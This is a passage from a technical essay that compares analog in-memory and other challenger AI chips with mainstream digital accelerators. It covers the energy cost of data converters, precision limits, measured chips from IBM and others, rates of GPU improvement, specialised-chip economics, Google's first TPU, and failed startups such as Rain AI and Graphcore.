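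In the second case, a much smaller saving on the arithmetic would have done nearly as well. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) compares an analog accelerator that performs 128 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS per watt) with a digital multiplier that performs 5, both in 28-nanometer silicon. The analog accelerator is about 26 times as efficient. With s = 26 instead of 1,000, the overall gain falls only from 6.6 to 5.4. At that point, engineers could improve the system more by reducing the remaining 10 percent and the overhead.

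The escape claim in the first section assumed a hundredfold gain. Even if the arithmetic used no energy and there were no overhead, this gain would require arithmetic to have accounted for at least 99 percent of the original energy.

If a published array figure already includes the converters, they are part of s in the formula, and counting them again in c would understate the gain. Many published figures include an array's converters but leave out the controllers, clocks and wiring that connect arrays.

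### What an extra bit of precision costs

Analog circuits need a lot of energy to be precise because of thermal noise, which comes from the random motion of electrons. The size of the noise voltage on a capacitor is proportional to the square root of kT/C, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and C the capacitance. Each extra bit of precision doubles the number of levels the circuit must distinguish, so the noise has to fall by half. That takes four times the capacitance, and so four times the energy to charge it.

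A digital multiplier gets an extra bit by adding circuitry, and its energy use grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Going from 4 bits to 8 therefore multiplies its energy use by about 4, whereas the same change in an analog circuit limited by noise multiplies energy use by about 256.

Sarpeshkar made the general argument in 1998, concluding in *Analog Versus Digital* that the most efficient computer would combine analog and digital methods and spread its information over many wires, each with moderate precision. Sarpeshkar (2014), in *Analog synthetic biology*, applied the same reasoning to living cells. Adding two numbers in a yeast cell would take two genes in an analog design, at any precision, while a 10-bit digital design would need 163 logic gates. But as precision rises, the analog design eventually uses more energy than the digital one, because a single signal has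 to carry all the information and making it more precise takes ever more molecules. Sarpeshkar estimates that the two designs use equal energy at nearly 10 bits.

The crossing point varies by technology and task. For electronic sensors, *Low-Power Analog Processing for Sensing Applications* puts the analog advantage mainly below a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, or about 6.5 bits. For neural networks, Murmann thinks analog will struggle to compete above 6 or 7 bits.

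Murmann's model of an array divides the energy of one MAC into three parts:

energy per MAC = (energy per conversion / N) + capacitors + logic

N is the number of rows that share a converter. With the values Murmann chose for an array of 1,152 rows in 28-nanometer silicon, the model gives these results:

| Bits in inputs and weights | Converter, fJ per MAC | Capacitors and logic, fJ per MAC | Total |
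|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 11.2 |
| 8 | 67 | 11 | 78 |

The converter uses about a quarter of the energy at 4 bits and about 86 percent at 8 bits. At 8 bits, the total is about half the energy of a good digital multiply-accumulate operation, not counting the energy the analog chip uses for memory and data movement outside the array.

Adding rows saves energy only up to a point. As a column adds up more products, positive and negative ones partly cancel, so the typical signal shrinks relative to the converter's range and the converter has to detect finer differences. In Murmann's model, four times as many rows halve the relative signal, which quadruples the energy of a noise-limited conversion. Each conversion then covers four times as many products, so the conversion energy per product stays the same. An array needs at least a few hundred rows to be efficient,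 but thousands more may add little.

*Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) reports that converters take up to 60 percent of the energy in leading analog in-memory chips. In ISAAC, a widely cited accelerator design, the circuits around the memory use about half of each array block's energy, and converters use the largest share of that, according to *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026).

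It is harder to determine how much precision a network needs. *Analog/Mixed-Signal Hardware Error Modeling*, from Nvidia, predicted that analog hardware would need at least 300 fJ per MAC to run ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, with less than 0.4 percent loss of accuracy. That is about 80 times Murmann's figure for 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia sells chips that compete with analog hardware, and its estimate applies to designs in which converters dominate energy use. But the two figures are also not directly comparable, because Murmann calculated the energy for a fixed number of bits, while the Nvidia model estimated the energy needed to keep a whole network at a fixed accuracy.

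### What stays digital in a language model

Analog arrays work best with weights that never change, but a transformer also multiplies numbers it has just computed. In its attention step, the model compares the current token with every earlier token and combines information from the relevant ones. It stores the numbers for earlier tokens in the key-value cache, which differs for every conversation and grows with every token.

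The phase-change cells in IBM's chip cannot keep up with such changes. They store a weight by melting and recrystallizing a tiny piece of material, which is slow, takes considerable energy and eventually wears the cell out. Ambrogio and colleagues therefore require every weight to be in place before inference begins, and they note that attention requires converting the chip's signals to digital form. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) discusses an analog alternative, gain cells, which store a value as charge and can be rewritten quickly.

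Normalization usually stays digital too. It rescales a whole list of numbers to a standard range, using sums, a square root and a division. Normalization accounts for few operations, but the results have to leave the analog array before it can start. If the model occupies several chips, they also have to exchange these results, and sending data between chips takes far more energy than moving it across one.

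A small share of the operations can use a large share of the energy. *SMART-AIMC* (2026) analyzes a workload in which analog arrays handled 829 billion operations and the rest of the system handled 69 billion. The arrays used less total energy than the rest of the system at every converter resolution, so the 8 percent of operations outside the arrays accounted for more than half of the combined energy.

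*MEGATRON* (Nadalini, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed case. It describes a chip that combines a phase-change array with eight digital processor cores and a digital accelerator for functions such as those in attention. The paper uses measurements from this chip to model a larger version running one layer of SmolLM-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters.

The array sped up the fixed-weight multiplications about 60-fold while the model processed its prompt, and the digital accelerator sped up its own functions about 14-fold. The whole layer became only about 2.5 times faster, with a similar gain in energy. Applied to time, the formula implies that the two accelerators had taken over between 60 and 65 percent of the original running time. Attention accounts for much of the rest. The layer has 3.5 million fixed weights, so each token needs 3.5 million MACs with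 them. A token that attends to 2,048 others needs about 2.4 million more MACs with changing data, which stay on the ordinary cores.

The energy gain was much larger, about 10.5-fold, when the model was producing text. At this stage, a conventional chip serving one user has to read every weight again for each new token. Nadalini and colleagues assumed that reading one bit from external memory takes 5,000 femtojoules (fJ), so reading a 4-bit weight takes 20,000 fJ. They measured about 106 fJ for one analog multiply-accumulate operation, and keeping the weights in the array eliminates the external reads.

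Most of the analog array's energy saving comes from storing the weights on the chip, which avoids reading them from external memory. Digital chips such as IBM's NorthPole avoid those reads too. Data centers can also reduce the energy spent on external reads by reading each weight once for many users. With 64 users, that energy falls to about 310 femtojoules per multiply-accumulate operation, which shrinks the analog array's advantage.

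### IBM's speech-recognition chip, from array to system

The 2023 IBM chip is one of the best documented cases because its designers published its efficiency at several levels. The 14-nanometer chip has 34 arrays with 35 million phase-change cells in total. The team ran two tasks on it.

The first task was recognizing 12 spoken keywords. The chip ran the whole network in analog form and classified 86.14 percent of the test words correctly, compared with 86.75 percent in software. It took 2.4 microseconds for each piece of audio, 7 times faster than the best result in MLPerf, an industry benchmark.

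The second task was transcribing speech with a network of 45 million weights, which filled five chips. The chips performed more than 99 percent of the operations. In ordinary software the network got 7.45 percent of words wrong. On the chips it got 9.48 percent wrong at first, and 9.26 percent after the team spread the most sensitive weights over more rows to average out the noise. The analog version came close to MLPerf's limit for matching the original, 8.38 percent, but missed it. A week later, without recalibration, the first version's error rate had risen to 9.89 percent.

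| What the figure covers | TOPS per watt |
|---|---|
| One array at its peak | 20.0 |
| The most efficient of the five chips | 12.4 |
| All five chips on the transcription task | 7.09 |
| The five chips plus estimated digital processing | 6.94 |
| The same system with the more accurate weights | 6.70 |

The complete system kept about a third of the array's efficiency. Most of the loss came from moving data into and out of the arrays and from partly empty arrays. The fifth chip was the least efficient because it used only 13 of its 34 arrays but still had to run much of its communication network. Digital arithmetic caused little of the loss, because the transcription network needed only one digital operation for every 325 analog ones.

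An operation uses 50 fJ at the array's peak efficiency of 20 TOPS per watt and 144 fJ at the full system's 6.94. If the array kept its peak efficiency in the full system, eliminating the energy used for analog multiplication would raise the system's efficiency by only about half.

Ambrogio and colleagues estimate that the system would transcribe 14 times as many samples per joule as the best MLPerf entry. This is a substantial gain on a commercially relevant task, especially since the competing systems benefited from processing many samples at once. But the team tested one chip at a time rather than a complete machine, saving each chip's output and feeding it to the next, and estimated the energy of the digital circuits by simulation. The calculation also leaves out voltage regulators and other external parts, while the MLPerf entries were complete systems drawing between 300 and 3,500 watts.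 An earlier simulation of a similar but more complete design had predicted gains of 40 to 140 times over GPUs.

The task also suited the hardware, because the speech network has large, fixed weight matrices and doesn't use attention, the hardest part of a transformer to run in analog form.

Greater accuracy would have required more energy. The chips performed about as well as software with 4.2-bit weights, but the network needed about 5.4 bits to meet the benchmark's limit. If thermal noise were the only source of error, closing that gap with energy alone would take nearly six times as much. But much of the error comes from imperfect weights and edge circuits, which more energy does not fix.

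IBM's HERMES, another phase-change chip from 2023, shows the same trade-off on a single device. According to Katti and colleagues, it reaches 9.76 TOPS per watt in its low-precision mode and 2.48 in its high-precision mode. The H100's peak is 5.65, so by these figures HERMES is more efficient only in its low-precision mode.

### Measurements since 2023

MEGATRON, which Nadalini and colleagues built in an older 28-nanometer process, is more efficient than the IBM speech chip. It reached 57.5 TOPS per watt when it multiplied its weights by many inputs in succession, and 18.9 when it handled one input at a time. The lower figure matters more for a language model writing text for one user. The chip's digital cores reached up to 3.5 TOPS per watt with 4-bit numbers, so the analog advantage was between 5-fold and 16-fold. But MEGATRON stores only 2 million weights, too few for even one layer of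 SmolLM-135M.

IBM and the memory manufacturer Micron have worked on increasing capacity instead. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-nanometer logic chip bonded onto flash memory of the kind that stores files in phones, with cells stacked in many layers. The device holds 4.8 million weights per square millimeter, more than 70 times the density of the speech chip. A model with 70 billion weights would fit on a fifth of a silicon wafer at this density, compared with about 15 full wafers at the speech chip's density.

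The trade-off was lower efficiency, only 4.2 TOPS per watt with the equivalent of 3-bit weights. This is about 476 fJ per MAC, more than twice Murmann's figure for a complete 8-bit digital MAC. The chip is an early prototype with circuits that a product would not need, and Narayanan and colleagues expect better designs to be more efficient. The prototype lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy on an easy image-recognition test with 10 categories and 3.2 points on a harder one with 100.

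Among the recent in-memory designs that Narayanan and colleagues compare with their chip, the most efficient achieves 62.8 TOPS per watt with 8-bit precision. It does its arithmetic digitally, so it needs no data converters. However, it holds only about 130,000 weights, and its efficiency figure leaves out the energy of loading new ones, so it could not run a large model at that efficiency.

### How analog designers can keep more of the saving

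Designers of analog chips have good ways to reduce these losses. Larger arrays spread each conversion over more MACs. IBM's speech chip can sum as many as 2,048 products before each conversion. For simple layers, it can also pass results from one array to the next as pulses, with no conversion in between.

Unavoidable conversions can be made to use less energy. Most converters find a value through a series of comparisons, and *SimSkip* skips some of them when neighboring results are similar, which saves an estimated 27 percent of converter energy in one configuration. *SMART-AIMC* gives different parts of a network different converter resolutions. If a network can do without one bit of resolution, removing it saves three quarters of the energy of each conversion in a noise-limited converter.

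Training can make a network tolerate some of the noise that the hardware would otherwise have to remove. Before running the keyword task, the IBM team retrained the network with random noise added to its weights and signals, so that it learned to work despite small errors. The Nvidia study also found that such retraining recovered much of the accuracy lost to analog errors. The retraining usually runs on digital machines because, as Murmann notes, training needs at least 8-bit floating-point numbers.

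These methods succeed when a few hundred or more rows share each converter, about 4 to 6 bits of precision are enough, all the weights fit on the chip, and fixed-weight multiplication accounts for most of the original energy use. Keyword spotting meets these conditions, and speech transcription mostly does too. A small language model that serves one person on a phone may also meet them while its context is short.

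Energy savings in the arithmetic help less when a model has to read long documents, because attention then takes a growing share of the work. They also help less in a busy data center, where GPUs already share each weight among many users. A poor fit between the network and the array can also undo the gain. Murmann cites a chip with small 64-by-64 arrays whose efficiency fell by a factor of about 4.5 once its designers counted access to external buffers. In 2021 Murmann thought analog designs in standard silicon could realistically beat custom digital hardware by a factor of 5 to 10, but only if the designers took the whole system into account.

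## How far mainstream accelerators move while a challenger is being built

Murmann's estimate of a 5- to 10-fold analog advantage applies to chips of the same date. A challenger is a chip that works on a different principle and that its makers hope will replace mainstream accelerators for some AI work. It takes years to design, manufacture and supply with software. Mainstream accelerators improve during those years, so the first customers compare the challenger with better chips than its designers did.

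### How a lead shrinks

Suppose a challenger starts with an advantage of A over the best mainstream chip, and mainstream chips improve by a factor of r each year. After T years,

remaining lead = A / r^T

If mainstream accelerators improve by 40 percent a year, a challenger's tenfold lead shrinks to 3.6-fold after three years and 1.9-fold after five, and disappears after 6.8. Progress used to be faster. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a finding that operations per joule doubled every 18 months until 2000. At that pace, a tenfold lead would have lasted five years.

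A new chip's advantage starts shrinking when the chip it is compared with is released. If a startup measures a tenfold gain over a two-year-old chip and needs three more years to ship its own, mainstream chips will have had five years to improve, and its gain over the newest of them will be only 1.9-fold at launch. Two years later, the newest mainstream chips will have overtaken it.

Larger leads last much longer. If mainstream accelerators improve by 40 percent a year, they would take almost 14 years to close a true hundredfold lead and about 20 to close a true thousandfold one. Ordinary progress can explain why chips with modest leads failed, but it would offer little protection against a chip with a very large lead.

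The formula also assumes that the challenger does not improve. If its makers improve it by a factor of q each year, its lead after T years is A × (q/r)^T, so it keeps its lead as long as q is at least r. Some challengers have room to improve that fast because they use old manufacturing processes and could move to newer ones. Analog designs gain less from such a move than digital ones because smaller transistors vary more.

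### How fast accelerators improve now

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, measured the 40 percent rate for leading GPUs and TPUs doing 16-bit arithmetic in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Its *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, repeats the figure but also gives a doubling time of about 2.7 years. That is inconsistent with 40 percent annual growth, which would double efficiency in 2.1 years, and implies a rate of 29 percent instead. According to the same page, Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020, which works out to about 32 percent a year and is closer to the slower rate.

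Performance per dollar has risen faster. Epoch AI estimates that it grew 49 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. The measure multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so switching to numbers with fewer bits doesn't count as progress by itself. Growth was 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100 percent a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A challenger that arrives when growth is slow can therefore seem to have a secure position until the next mainstream generation ships.

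| Annual improvement | Basis | Tenfold lead lasts | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | Efficiency, doubling every 2.7 years | 9.0 years | 17.9 | 26.9 |
| 40% | Efficiency at 16 bits | 6.8 years | 13.7 | 20.5 |
| 49% | Performance per dollar since 2023 | 5.8 years | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| 59% | Efficiency before 2000, doubling every 18 months | 5.0 years | 10.0 | 14.9 |

These rates describe chip specifications, but complete systems can improve much faster or slower, depending on the task. In MLPerf training results from November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its Vera Rubin system performed up to twice as well as its predecessor, Blackwell Ultra. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a gain of more than tenfold in work per watt for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps. In one generation,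 a challenger with a tenfold lead over Blackwell would have lost up to half of that lead in training and all of it in agentic inference.

Nvidia's tests have produced even larger numbers. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a gain of up to 30-fold over the Blackwell-based GB300 on agentic coding. *DeepSeek-V4-PRO AI测试* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, cites Nvidia figures in which the GB300 produces 15 times the output per megawatt of the older H200 on the same workload. Together, the two gains multiply to up to 450-fold, far more than any improvement in the chips' arithmetic. Such ratios depend heavily on how quickly the system has to answer. An older machine running near its fastest response speed serves very few users at once, so almost any newer machine looks vastly better.

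A broader measure shows a smaller effect in the same direction. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore delivered about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. The table is therefore probably too favorable to a challenger that aims at this market.

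### Where the gains came from, and what is left

In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, put the gain in the company's inference performance per chip at about 5,000-fold in 12 years, and the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold. He attributed a factor of 32 in performance to smaller number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 3 to better manufacturing processes, 2 to sparsity (skipping multiplications by zero) and 2 to larger chips.

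A 1,250-fold gain in 12 years is 81 percent a year, about twice Epoch AI's rate. Most of the difference comes from precision, because Dally compares 32-bit arithmetic in 2012 with 4-bit arithmetic in 2024. Without the 32-fold gain from lower precision, the improvement is about 39-fold, or 36 percent a year. Anyone who tests a 4-bit challenger should therefore run the GPU at 4 bits too.

Smaller number formats were the largest source of progress, but they can't shrink much further. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput, but accelerators already use 8 or 4 bits, and Epoch AI sees little or no room below that. Designers can still make better use of 4 bits. An experimental Nvidia chip gives each small group of numbers its own scale factor, so 4 bits are enough to cover the range within the group. It reached 95.6 TOPS per watt when half of its inputs were zero. The analog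 chip MEGATRON peaked at 57.5 TOPS per watt, but it was made with a much older 28-nanometer process, while Nvidia's tiny test chip used a 5-nanometer process.

Complex instructions gave a one-time gain in efficiency. In Dally's example, fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs uses about 30 picojoules (10^-12 joules). A single 16-bit multiply-and-add uses only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 20 times the energy of the arithmetic. A matrix unit multiplies whole blocks of numbers with one instruction, which cuts the overhead to between 16 and 22 percent of the arithmetic energy. Removing the remaining overhead would improve efficiency by about a fifth at most.

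Improvements in manufacturing contributed surprisingly little, about 10 percent a year. So the end of Moore's law, the trend toward smaller and cheaper transistors, would remove only a small part of recent progress. But the larger sources of progress are closer to running out, so manufacturing gains will matter more from now on.

Memory has improved slowly and has more room to improve. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, using data up to 2023, found that memory bandwidth doubled only every four years. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, gives 640 picojoules for reading a 32-bit number from external memory, 5 picojoules for reading it from a small memory beside the arithmetic units, and 3.7 picojoules for the multiplication. Stacking memory on top of the processor, one of the directions Dally lists, could close part of the gap between the two kinds of read without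 changing how the chip computes.

Advanced packaging helps in a similar way. Nvidia's B200 joins two chips, each as large as the manufacturing equipment allows, so that they work as one GPU. According to Ho and colleagues, sending one bit off a chip takes 1 to 10 picojoules, compared with 0.6 for sending it across the chip, so shorter connections save energy. But much of the gain from packaging is more performance per unit, which also takes more power.

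Software improves chips that customers already own. Dally reported that the A100 became up to 2.5 times faster on MLPerf training tests in two and a half years, on unchanged hardware. A startup still using launch-day A100 measurements at the end of that period would have overstated its lead even over the A100. Dally expects more efficient models to save a further factor of 10 to 100, but a challenger that can run the same models gets the same benefit, so its relative lead doesn't change.

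Dally expected about another tenfold hardware gain from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. At 40 percent a year, the industry would reach that limit by about 2031. Dally works for the market leader, which gives him a reason to be optimistic, but his forecast is well within the physical limits.

### How far digital chips can go

Ho and colleagues estimated those limits from physics. Landauer's principle sets a minimum for the heat released by erasing a bit, and a transistor probably needs 10 to 100 times that minimum to switch reliably. Each 4-bit operation requires 30 to 3,000 transistors to switch. The chip also has to charge its wires, and engineers have barely reduced the charge needed per centimeter in one or two decades. After adding leakage, the current that escapes even when nothing switches, they estimated a maximum of about 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule.

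That is roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023, enough for efficiency to improve 40 percent a year until about 2039. Ho and colleagues aimed only to be right within a factor of ten, and an error of that size would move the date to 2032 or 2046. They also excluded reversible logic, which recovers energy that ordinary circuits release as heat. Mead's forecast is another reason for caution, since digital chips have already beaten his limit more than 5,000-fold.

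If the estimate is right, ordinary progress can also erase only so much of a lead. A challenger that was truly 1,000 times as efficient as the chips of 2023, at the same precision, would still be 5 times as efficient as digital chips when they stopped improving.

### When a specialized chip repays its cost

A faster chip can still lose money. Its makers have to recover the design cost from a limited number of sales while the standard product gets better. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, combined these pressures in one model. A buyer can spend the same money on one specialized chip or on a series of standard chips, each better than the last. The specialized chip is the better purchase if

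Ps / Pu ≥ ((1 + λ)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + λ))

Ps and Pu are the initial performance of the specialized and the standard chip, and λ is the standard chip's annual rate of improvement, so 1 + λ is r in the earlier formula. T is the number of years a buyer could stay supplied with standard chips for the price of one specialized chip. The right-hand side is the average performance of the standard chips over those years, relative to the first one.

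Costs determine T:

T = (m / 2) × (1 + F / (κN))

Here m is the number of years a buyer keeps a standard chip, F is the fixed cost of developing the specialized chip, κ is the cost of making one more chip of either kind, and N is the number of specialized chips. The 2 comes from assuming that fixed costs double the cost of a standard chip.

Thompson and Spanuth assume that a standard chip lasts 4 years and that a specialized chip has a fixed cost of $30 million plus $50 per chip for production. In one case, the specialized chip is 10 times as fast as a standard chip, and standard chips improve by 48 percent a year, as they did between 2000 and 2004. If the company makes 167,000 specialized chips, each one costs about $180 in fixed costs plus $50 for production, or $230 in all. A standard chip costs $100, so the price of one specialized chip buys 2.3 standard chips, which last 9.2 years when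 used one after another. Over that time the standard chips average about 10 times their initial performance, so the specialized chip just breaks even.

| Initial speed advantage | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10-fold | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The right-hand column uses the rate for 2008 to 2013, when progress in standard processors had slowed sharply. Its thresholds are too low to take literally. With 27,000 chips, each would cost almost 12 times as much as a standard one, and T would be 46 years, which is longer than anyone keeps an AI chip. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it.

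The slowdown in ordinary processors made room for GPUs and TPUs. A company that wants to displace those accelerators now has a much harder task, because their performance per dollar has been growing 49 percent a year, almost exactly the rate in the middle column.

Higher prices help the challenger somewhat, since the model depends on F relative to κN. Suppose a data-center chip costs $500 million to develop and $5,000 to make. It would break even at about 28,000 chips with a tenfold advantage and about 167,000 with a twofold advantage. These inputs are illustrative and leave out software. Thompson and Spanuth estimated that rewriting code costs $11 per line. That adds about $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines and about $500 million for one the size of Microsoft Office, which would double the fixed cost in this example.

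### Google's first TPU

Google's first TPU had a large initial lead, a guaranteed customer and very little delay. Google started the project in 2013, aiming for an inference chip with 10 times the performance per dollar of GPUs. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months. If mainstream accelerators improve by 40 percent a year, a 15-month delay erases about a third of a challenger's lead, and a five-year delay erases more than four fifths.

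Google's TPU had 65,536 multiply-accumulate units for 8-bit numbers and could perform up to 92 trillion operations per second. Jouppi and colleagues tested it on six neural networks from Google's services, which represented 95 percent of the company's inference work. They compared it with an Intel Haswell processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU, both of which Google had in its data centers in 2015. Weighted by how much Google used each network, the TPU was 15 times as fast as one K80 chip and 29 times as fast as the Haswell.

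Its performance per watt was 25 to 29 times the K80's excluding the host servers, which feed data to the accelerators, and 14 to 16 times including them. The better-known range of 30 to 80 times also excludes the host servers. Even the lower figures are very large for a working commercial system.

The TPU's speed relative to the K80 varied widely between networks, from 60 times as fast on one to no faster on another. On four of the six networks, the TPU spent much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, and on average it delivered only 21 of its 92 trillion operations per second. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that giving the TPU the K80's faster type of memory would have roughly tripled its performance. One service had to answer within 7 milliseconds, which left no time to collect large batches of requests. Under that limit, the K80 reached 37 percent of its maximum throughput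 and the TPU reached 80 percent.

Jouppi and colleagues disclosed that the Haswell in their comparison ran floating-point code, and that one network ran about 3.5 times faster on it when engineers rewrote the code for 8-bit arithmetic. If every network had gained as much, the TPU's advantage in performance per watt over the Haswell, excluding host servers, would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

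"In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit" also mentions a newer Nvidia GPU, the P40, which was not available in early 2015. It could perform 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 250 watts. The TPU's peak operations per watt of rated power were about 66 times the K80's, at the clock speed Google used for the K80, but only about 6.5 times the P40's. The P40 used a newer manufacturing process and, unlike the K80, had fast 8-bit arithmetic. These are peak figures, and the P40 might have delivered much less under Google's response-time limits. Still, most of the TPU's lead in peak efficiency was gone by the time the paper came out.

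Nvidia then added matrix units to its GPUs. The P100 peaked at 21 trillion operations per second. The V100 of 2017, with units that multiply small blocks of 16-bit numbers, reached 125 trillion, more than the TPU reached with 8-bit numbers. Later GPUs added support for 8-bit matrix arithmetic, then sparsity, then 4-bit numbers. Nvidia probably didn't copy the matrix units from Google's paper, because the paper appeared in the same year as the V100 and a new GPU takes more than a year to design. Engineers at both companies were looking at the same workload, and matrix multiplication was the obvious thing to speed up.

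The first TPU lost its lead, but Google stayed competitive because it kept releasing new ones and improved its design about as fast as Nvidia did. A single chip with a tenfold lead would have been obsolete years ago. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s.

### How incumbents absorb a challenger's ideas

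Large chipmakers can profit from good ideas they didn't invent. Nvidia also builds experimental accelerators, which Dally calls "testbeds" for the cores of its GPUs. Two of those he lists, EIE from 2016 and SCNN from 2017, saved work by skipping zeros. The A100 of 2020 included a simpler form of this idea. If two of every four weights are zero, the chip can skip them and run up to twice as fast.

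Mainstream accelerators have adopted low precision, matrix units and sparsity, so customers get these features in a product that already runs their software. A challenger can then sell only whatever advantage remains, and it still has to persuade buyers to switch. Digital designers can also put memory close to the arithmetic, as NorthPole's designers did. Analog multiplication would be harder for mainstream chips to adopt, because it needs data converters and often unusual memory cells.

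Mainstream accelerators improve through a cycle that Thompson and Spanuth describe, in which sales finance better chips and better chips attract more buyers. They put the fixed cost of a specialized chip made with leading-edge technology at about $80 million in 2018. In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, or about $80 million every hour and a half. Even if a new design now costs ten times as much, Nvidia can pursue several ideas at once and drop those that fail, whereas a startup usually has to choose one.

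Nvidia could also cut its prices. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Part of that gap exists because Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. A challenger with a twofold cost advantage could lose much of it as soon as Nvidia lowered that margin.

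The cycle can also run in reverse. If enough customers left for specialized chips, Nvidia would have less money to invest and its GPUs would improve more slowly. There is little sign of this so far. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in computing power sold each quarter at 2.5-fold a year, and Nvidia still accounted for more than 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025. Most of the rest came from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Their digital accelerators are improving too, so a challenger would have to advance faster than several companies' chips even if Nvidia slowed down.

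## How often challengers have succeeded

Google's first TPU overtook established chips, at least for a while. One way to judge whether another challenger will do the same is to look at the base rate, the share of similar past attempts that succeeded. That share depends heavily on what counts as a similar attempt and as success, so researchers should define both before looking at the outcomes.

The claim being tested is that a chip built on a different principle will do AI work at least ten times as efficiently as standard chips. Ten years from the first announcement is a fair deadline, since a new kind of device needs much longer than the 15 months Google took. A case closes early if the company shuts down or drops the product. The count excludes chips still within their ten years, because treating them as failures would make the success rate too low.

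Success can mean at least three things:

- Sales: customers bought the chip as a working product.
- Share: the chip and its successors did at least 1 percent of the world's AI computing for five years.
- Gain: the chip delivered a tenfold or greater improvement in energy or speed over the best standard chip on sale, in a complete system doing real work.

The thresholds are arbitrary, but the distinction matters because a chip can sell without changing anything outside its niche. The escape claim requires a chip that achieves both the share and the gain.

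### Attempts that have ended

Adaptive Solutions and Nestor found customers for their neural chips in the 1980s and 1990s, but none of the 17 machines on Das's list gained a lasting place in AI computing, mainly because standard processors caught up. Bell Labs' ANNA achieved a large gain in speed, but its developers still dropped it. Optical computing is also an old idea. In Computer Architecture Today, Das describes a BPD Corp machine that sent signals with LED arrays and received them with phototransistors, as well as holographic designs from Caltech, Hughes, Mitsubishi and Tokyo University.

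IBM's TrueNorth, a digital spiking chip that came out in August 2014, could recognize objects in video while drawing about 70 milliwatts. Its chief designer, Dharmendra Modha, said it was ready for commercial use and that IBM was looking for customers, according to Electronics360's *IBM Seeks Customers For Neural Network Breakthrough* (2014). Asked why neural hardware should succeed now, Modha said conventional processors had kept improving in the past but were hitting a limit on power density.

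IBM never sold TrueNorth widely. Neural Loop's *TrueNorth* lists the chip as "End Of Life", and it is now in the Computer History Museum. Its successor, NorthPole, is there too, as Modha (2024) announced in *NorthPole in Computer History Museum*. NorthPole runs on a clock and, as far as The Next Platform could tell, does ordinary matrix arithmetic instead of imitating nerve cells. It processed 25 times as many images per joule as Nvidia's V100 and 5 times as many as the newer H100. So IBM's team got its best results after moving closer to conventional design, but IBM still calls NorthPole a proof of concept.

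Rain AI started in 2017 with a more radical plan. Its early pitch on startup investor Y Combinator's site described spiking neurons connected by a network of nanowires that would use far less power than GPUs. Data Center Dynamics reported that OpenAI signed a letter of intent in 2019 to buy $51 million of chips. The letter was not binding and depended on a successful pilot. OpenAI never bought any chips, and Rain laid off nearly all its employees in June 2025 after failing to find a buyer, according to The Information's *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition*.

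Luminous Computing set out in 2018 to do neural-network arithmetic with light, but gave up the idea within a few years. Its co-founder Marcus Gomez told The Next Platform that Nvidia's A100 spends only 10 to 20 percent of its time computing and most of the rest moving data. If that is right, even instant multiplication would make the A100 at most 1.25 times as fast. Luminous therefore switched to building a supercomputer from digital chips connected by optical links, and raised $105 million for it. In October 2023 a new company, Enosemi (2023), announced that it would license and sell Luminous's photonic designs.

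Lightmatter made a similar change. It set out to compute with light and now wants to supply the makers of GPUs. MIT News reports that its founders had built photonic chips at MIT and that its first products were a photonic AI processor and an optical interconnect called Passage. Contrary Research quotes a later statement by chief executive Nicholas Harris predicting that all GPUs for AI will be built on Passage within a few years.

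Two digital challengers also failed. One was Graphcore, a British company that won a contract with Microsoft in 2019 and whose chips ran some AI workloads up to 16 times as fast as rival hardware, according to Techzine. Investors valued it at $2.8 billion in 2020, but in 2022 it had sales of only $2.7 million and a pre-tax loss of $205 million, Alliance News reported. SoftBank bought it in 2024 for about $600 million, less than the $700 million Graphcore had raised, according to a Financial Times report cited in Computing's *SoftBank acquires British AI chipmaker Graphcore*.

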